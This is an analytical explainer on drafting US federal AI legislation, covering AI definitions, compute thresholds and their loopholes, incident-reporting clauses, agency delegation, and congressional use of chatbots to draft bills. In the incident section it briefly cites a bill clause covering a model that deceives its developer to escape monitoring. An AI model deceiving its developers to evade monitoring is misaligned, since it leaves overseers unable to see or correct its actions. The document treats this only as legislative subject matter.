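Definitions are the hardest part of most AI bills because they determine who must comply. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A second sentence adds that AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to suggest information or actions.

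It is unclear whether a system must do everything in the definition's second sentence to qualify. The definition could cover quite simple forecasting software if that sentence is optional, but if it is mandatory, a company could dispute whether a chatbot "perceives" anything. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill resolves this by requiring a system to meet both parts.

A broad definition of AI does little harm in a law that coordinates research, but it matters when the same words decide who pays a fine. One bill defines an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs even partly on AI. Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group, argues that this wording could reach data centres. The words "hardware" and "utility" make that argument possible, though it seems a stretch to apply them to a building.

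Borrowing a definition from federal law saves work if that law defines the term the drafter needs. The FRONTIER Act takes its meaning of "artificial intelligence model" from section 5002, which doesn't define that term. The Act's definition of "frontier model" depends on the missing one, because a frontier model is a kind of "foundation model", which is a kind of "artificial intelligence model". Restoring the June draft's definition, which was based on a model's weights, would fix the problem. The sample bill also needs a definition, because its clause (f)(2) uses the same term.

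Amending the federal definition of AI can cause confusion in other laws that refer to it. The *Definitions* section of a later research law, in title 42 of the U.S. Code, refers to section 9401 for the meaning of AI. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court described a general rule that a reference to a specific section adopts its wording at the time of the reference. If Congress changed the definition now, the research law might keep the old one.

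### Drawing a line with computing power

Many bills pick out the most powerful models by how much computing went into training them. A common estimate of this is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

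6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This is 20 per cent above a threshold of 10^26 operations. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, and the developer would not have to file reports. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the same model used 100 billion parameters for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. A bill that counted total parameters would treat the two designs the same.

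The three bills share the same number but differ in what surrounds it.

| | AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Its own, close to the federal one | An open list of four kinds of system | Borrowed from the 2020 Act |
| Computing line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
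| Later fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
| Minimum size of a covered developer | None | Over $50 million in yearly revenue | None for the basic duties |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often for a particular use. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 2 × 10^25 on later improvements. Both House texts would cover the model, but under the Senate bill the company could argue that only the first run counts.

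The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply when a different company does the fine-tuning. A start-up might download a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and adjust it with a tiny fraction of that computing. The Act counts the original training run together with changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but it doesn't specify whether the same company must have done both. On one reading, the start-up becomes a frontier developer and must report incidents, which fits poorly with the sponsors' aims. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, described the bill as focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

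The drafter could count only the operations that a company and its affiliates perform themselves. That would protect the start-up, but it would exempt a rich company that made a rival's open model more dangerous with moderate extra training. A revenue threshold, as in the June draft, would protect small firms without creating that exemption for large ones.

Developers can avoid the threshold more easily through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one so that it picks up some of the large model's abilities. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 per cent of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only in its emergency powers. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model, the order normally also covers modified versions and any later model trained "in substantial part"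 on its outputs. Adding a similar rule to the incident-reporting duty, which has none, would close the gap. But it could also cover many small developers who train on text from larger models, some of whom may not know where all their data came from.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

The June draft defines "critical safety incident" to include any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Users often find ways around chatbots' safeguards, so a developer could have to report each successful attempt. The FRONTIER Act replaces that clause with harm from a catastrophic risk, and adds cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises that risk. Both texts also list "loss of control" without defining it.

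Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does define a "loss-of-control scenario", but so broadly that it includes an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions, which almost every chatbot sometimes does. This does less harm in their bill because the term guides a government testing programme and doesn't trigger reports from companies. If a drafter copied the definition into clause (f)(4), companies would have to send the Commerce Department a large number of trivial reports. The illustration's list is too narrow, since it misses a model that has escaped its developer's control but hasn't yet hurt anyone.

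### Letting an agency change the definition

Computing costs and training methods change faster than Congress usually amends laws, so a sponsor may want an agency to keep the threshold current. The bill should give the agency that power expressly. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. The Court also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion, including the power to define a particular term. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

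Suppose the bill covered only "the most powerful AI models", and the Commerce Department issued a rule setting the line at 10^26 operations. A company could argue that nothing in the phrase supports that number. The department would have a stronger case if the bill included a clause like this:

> (i) REVISION.—The Secretary may by regulation increase or decrease the number of operations in subsection (f)(2) if the Secretary determines that the change is necessary to cover the models most likely to cause serious incidents.

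The clause states the number and the test for changing it, which also helps defend the law against a claim that Congress delegated its legislative power without guidance.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its threshold but never lower it, which assures companies that the department can't use the threshold to extend the law to smaller models. But the bill also tells the department to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing.

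The power also has a technical flaw, because it refers to the threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but that section has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The frontier model definition is paragraph (12), and "l" is the twelfth letter, so the reference probably survives from an earlier version. A court would very likely work this out, but Congress could easily prevent the argument by correcting the reference. Because the House office's work is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether its attorneys reviewed this text fully or only formatted it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor, so there may still be time to fix the error.

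Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This keeps Congress in full control, but the threshold could go out of date as easily as if the Secretary had no role.

Some drafters would define covered models by what they can do, without using a number. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined "dual-use foundation model" partly this way, citing capabilities such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. A capability test is closer to the actual danger and can cover a small distilled model, although the order also required at least tens of billions of parameters. But a developer may not know whether the law applies until it has trained and tested the model, and experts may disagree about the results. With a computing threshold, a company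 can estimate the figure before training starts, and an agency can check it against records.

A numerical threshold is the better starting point for a duty backed by fines, because companies can tell in advance whether they have to comply. For models below the threshold, the drafter can add a capability test that applies only after the agency notifies the developer that a particular model qualifies.

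## Does it help to bring text written by a chatbot or an outside group?

Staff sometimes attach a ready-made bill from an advocacy group, a company or a chatbot to their drafting request. Such a draft can help an office work out what it wants, but it often takes the attorneys extra time and may include policy choices that the member never considered.

### Why offices want ready-made text

Statutory text makes an idea concrete. An AI safety advocate who held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 recalled that many people asked for draft legislation and seemed to want a short version laid out like a bill. Staff had plenty of other issues, and a draft gave them something to accept, rewrite or reject.

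Anyone can now use a chatbot to draft a bill in minutes. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, says in Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that a language model could speed up "going from a blank page to having something on a page". A Republican aide quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) uses Microsoft's Copilot to write appropriations amendments.

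The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, built its own AI tool to generate text meant to satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule. The rule requires every provision of certain budget bills, which need only a simple majority in the Senate, to affect the budget. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the group used the tool in January to help prepare a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts.

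Text from outside groups and text from chatbots tend to cause different problems. A group usually knows its subject but has interests of its own. A company could propose a computing threshold just above its largest model, and a new fellow might mistake the number for a technical standard. A chatbot has no client, but if nobody gives it a threshold, it will probably copy one from similar bills, and staff may not notice they had a choice. Some outside groups now write their proposals with chatbots, so an office can get both problems at once.

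### What Politico reported

For a 2026 Politico investigation, Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the House office. According to The Next Web, one person who had advised the office on technology said its attorneys spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it themselves. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting said AI use was becoming routine in the House.

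Ballou, the office's former head, told Politico that AI has trouble working out whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. At the 21 per cent federal corporate tax rate, a $100,000 deduction saves a profitable company $21,000, while a $100,000 credit can save it the full amount. An AI start-up with no profits may get nothing from either that year but could still use a grant.

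Another person who works with the office described a bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has also worked with the office, warned that incorrect citations would introduce "thousands of bugs into our legal system". Human drafters make these mistakes too, but a chatbot's may be harder to spot because the surrounding text looks professional.

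The claim that fixing AI-written text takes longer than drafting from scratch comes from one anonymous person, although Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributes it to Politico's sources generally. Nobody seems to have timed the work. Burke had written more carefully, and on the record, in March 2026 that his office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" and that text from outside entities, human or computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. An advocacy group's draft can therefore slow the office down just as a chatbot's can.

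Politico reported that no bill voted on in either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written. This is only mildly reassuring, because one staffer said people who use AI tend not to talk about it, and a bill written mostly by people can still contain a bad clause from a chatbot. It is still unknown how many of the office's drafts come from chatbots, or whether those drafts contain more errors than ones by lobbyists or junior staff.

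In the best-known public case, a minor one, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an NDAA amendment in June 2026 with a summary that still included a timestamp and the label introducing Claude's answer. Luna said the office had used AI for the summary but not for the amendment. The episode shows that nobody read the summary carefully before filing it, but it provides little evidence about AI-written statutory text.

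### Is AI behind the growth in requests?

Requests to the House office rose 5.7 per cent over the first 13 months of the current Congress. Some coverage of the investigation cited a 72 per cent rise, which covers only the first 60 days. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* put that figure directly under its headline. When Burke reported the 72 per cent rise in 2025, he did not attribute it to AI.

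Neither figure measures the effect of AI, because both are counts of requests and don't show who wrote the attached text or how long the attorneys spent on it. A two-line email and a 90-page bill from a chatbot would each count as one request. Chatbots could add a lot of work without changing the total, or they could account for part of the increase.

The number of bills was also growing before chatbots were widely available. By Burke's count, members introduced 6,536 bills in the House in 2015 and 2016, and 9,709 in 2021 and 2022. Nearly all of that 49 per cent rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the next Congress the number rose by another 9 per cent.

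In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker found that members had widely adopted AI but were no more productive after accounting for how productive they had been before. The bills they proposed were also no different. This is some evidence against the idea that AI has caused a flood of new bills. The attorneys could still have more work, though, if members propose the same number of bills but send worse drafts.

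### Testing language models on a real bill

George Mason University's Baroni Center (2025), which studies government contracting, tried ChatGPT and Grok 3 on the FoRGED Act. Senator Roger Wicker introduced this long, complicated bill in December 2024 to overhaul how the Defense Department buys weapons and other goods.

The researchers used a spreadsheet to generate their questions. They asked ten about each of the 283 repeals in the bill and four about each of 30 recommendations, making 2,950 prompts in all. They call this "training" the models, but they only prompted them, which did not change the models. A panel of defence procurement experts then reviewed the results. It included a former general counsel of the Senate Armed Services Committee and some of the committee's current staff.

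The panel found parts of the analysis useful, including a discussion of "sunsetting" (making provisions expire after a set time). One reviewer said that doing the background research in minutes would have saved a lot of time on another recent study. But the models misread Title IV of the bill as increasing scrutiny of mergers, when it dealt mainly with qualification and testing and with money for tackling unresponsive sole suppliers. Reviewers also complained that the models sounded authoritative even when they had too little information, and that they relied on press releases, which are usually one-sided.

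This mostly tested legal and policy analysis, because the models worked on a bill that people had already written. The researchers published no error rate and did not compare the models with human analysts. They also did not measure savings in staff time or money, although George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting*, a later summary, presents the findings as evidence that AI could save both.

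The Congressional Research Service has reported a more worrying result for a simpler task. Fewer than 3 per cent of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries met its accuracy standards, according to Legis1's account of a June 2026 House hearing. Those standards are presumably strict, so some of the other summaries may still have been useful as rough guides. But an attorney needs more than that, because a single wrong word in a statute can change who has to comply.

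Language models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so a current one might well interpret Title IV correctly. Newer models should also make fewer citation errors, especially if they can look up the law. But a model can't determine whether a member wants a tax credit or a grant if the member hasn't decided. A good model could prompt staff for that decision, and staff can instruct it to do so before it writes anything.

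### Which AI tools can the attorneys use?

Reports about whether the House office can use AI seem to conflict. Charlotte Lee of Granicus, a government software company, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI but that Legislative Counsel "can't use" commercially available AI. Burke's March testimony describes a group of his staff evaluating Microsoft Copilot, with the House's authorisation, for work such as legal research. Copilot is commercial, so the office can't have a complete ban on commercial AI. Lee probably meant that attorneys may not use it for ordinary drafting.

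The staff who send requests have more freedom to use AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by August 2026 the House had approved Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for official work. Under House guidance, staff may use AI to help write a bill but not to finalise it, and they may not enter sensitive material such as constituents' information. Many staff don't know the rules, and nobody the reporters asked could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them.

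Senate staff could use ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Chat and Copilot Chat as of 23 September, according to an NPR report relayed in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026). The Senate bars agentic tools, such as Claude Code, that can access its drives or email on their own.

The House rule against finalising a bill with AI doesn't guarantee that a lawyer will read the bill. If staff send a chatbot's draft through the formatting-only track, they may be the only people who check its substance.

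The attorneys also have an older AI tool, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law. If a bill replaces "72 hours" with "24 hours" in a statute, for example, the software has to find the right provision, apply the instruction and show the change in context. If it can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error. Roll Call (2019) reported that the House Clerk's office was developing the tool for wider use, and that the drafting office's staff already had access but had to check its results.

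A comparison like this should make the numbering gap in the Great American AI Act draft easy to see. It is less useful for a freestanding bill, which doesn't change the words of any existing law. It also doesn't show an attorney whether 72 hours is a sensible deadline.

### Settling the policy before the text

Congress was starting from text long before chatbots. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes an older way of writing tax bills, drawing on *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting*, a 2019 study for which Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky interviewed government tax counsels. The process might begin with a "conceptual markup", in which members discussed the policy without statutory language. Ward Hussey, then the House Legislative Counsel, questioned staff about their choices, the consequences and other ways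 to reach the same goal. He and his colleague John Buckley wrote the text only after that.

The House tax committee, Ways and Means, stopped holding purely conceptual markups in the mid-1990s and began to require statutory language beforehand. Outside groups also sent in more proposals, and text increasingly came before the policy was settled.

The older method would probably have caught the problem Ballou describes, because someone would have asked whether members wanted a credit or a grant before anyone wrote either. But it gave a few drafters a lot of control and relied on specialist tax staff. A personal office working on its first AI bill doesn't have a drafter like Ward Hussey or a committee willing to spend an afternoon discussing its idea.

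TaxProf Blog argues that AI does the most harm when it is the only step between a policy idea and a bill, and that it could help if staff used it repeatedly in discussion with experts. This seems right, although good evidence from Congress is lacking. New Zealand's drafting office has tried something similar on a small scale. According to Apolitical, a platform for public servants, the office tested whether a language model could write a workable first draft of an explanatory note, which explains what a bill would do. Mistakes in a draft note are easier to contain than mistakes in the bill itself.

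A fellow working on an AI bill could start by asking a chatbot to list what the policy leaves undecided. The fellow could check that list against the House office's questions, take the important choices to the member, and then ask an attorney to draft the text. A trial draft may also help the member see what a choice would mean in practice, as long as nobody treats its wording as settled.

### What to send the attorney

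The most useful thing to send is a short policy memo, with any existing text attached and its source disclosed. For the incident-reporting bill, it might read:

> The senator wants developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. She has approved a civil penalty but not an amount. She has not decided whether to cover universities. We have attached a draft for reference. An advocacy group wrote sections 1 to 3. We wrote section 4 with a chatbot and have not checked its citations. The senator has approved the policy above but none of the draft's wording, so please change the text as needed.

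The attorney now knows which decisions came from the senator, which citations to distrust and what to ask next. Without the second paragraph, the attorney might keep a strange phrase from the chatbot, thinking the senator had chosen it.

The exact words sometimes matter, such as when two sponsors have negotiated a definition over several weeks or a companion bill has to match one already introduced in the other chamber. Staff should then tell the attorney which words are fixed and who agreed to them, so that those people can consider any legal problem before the wording changes.
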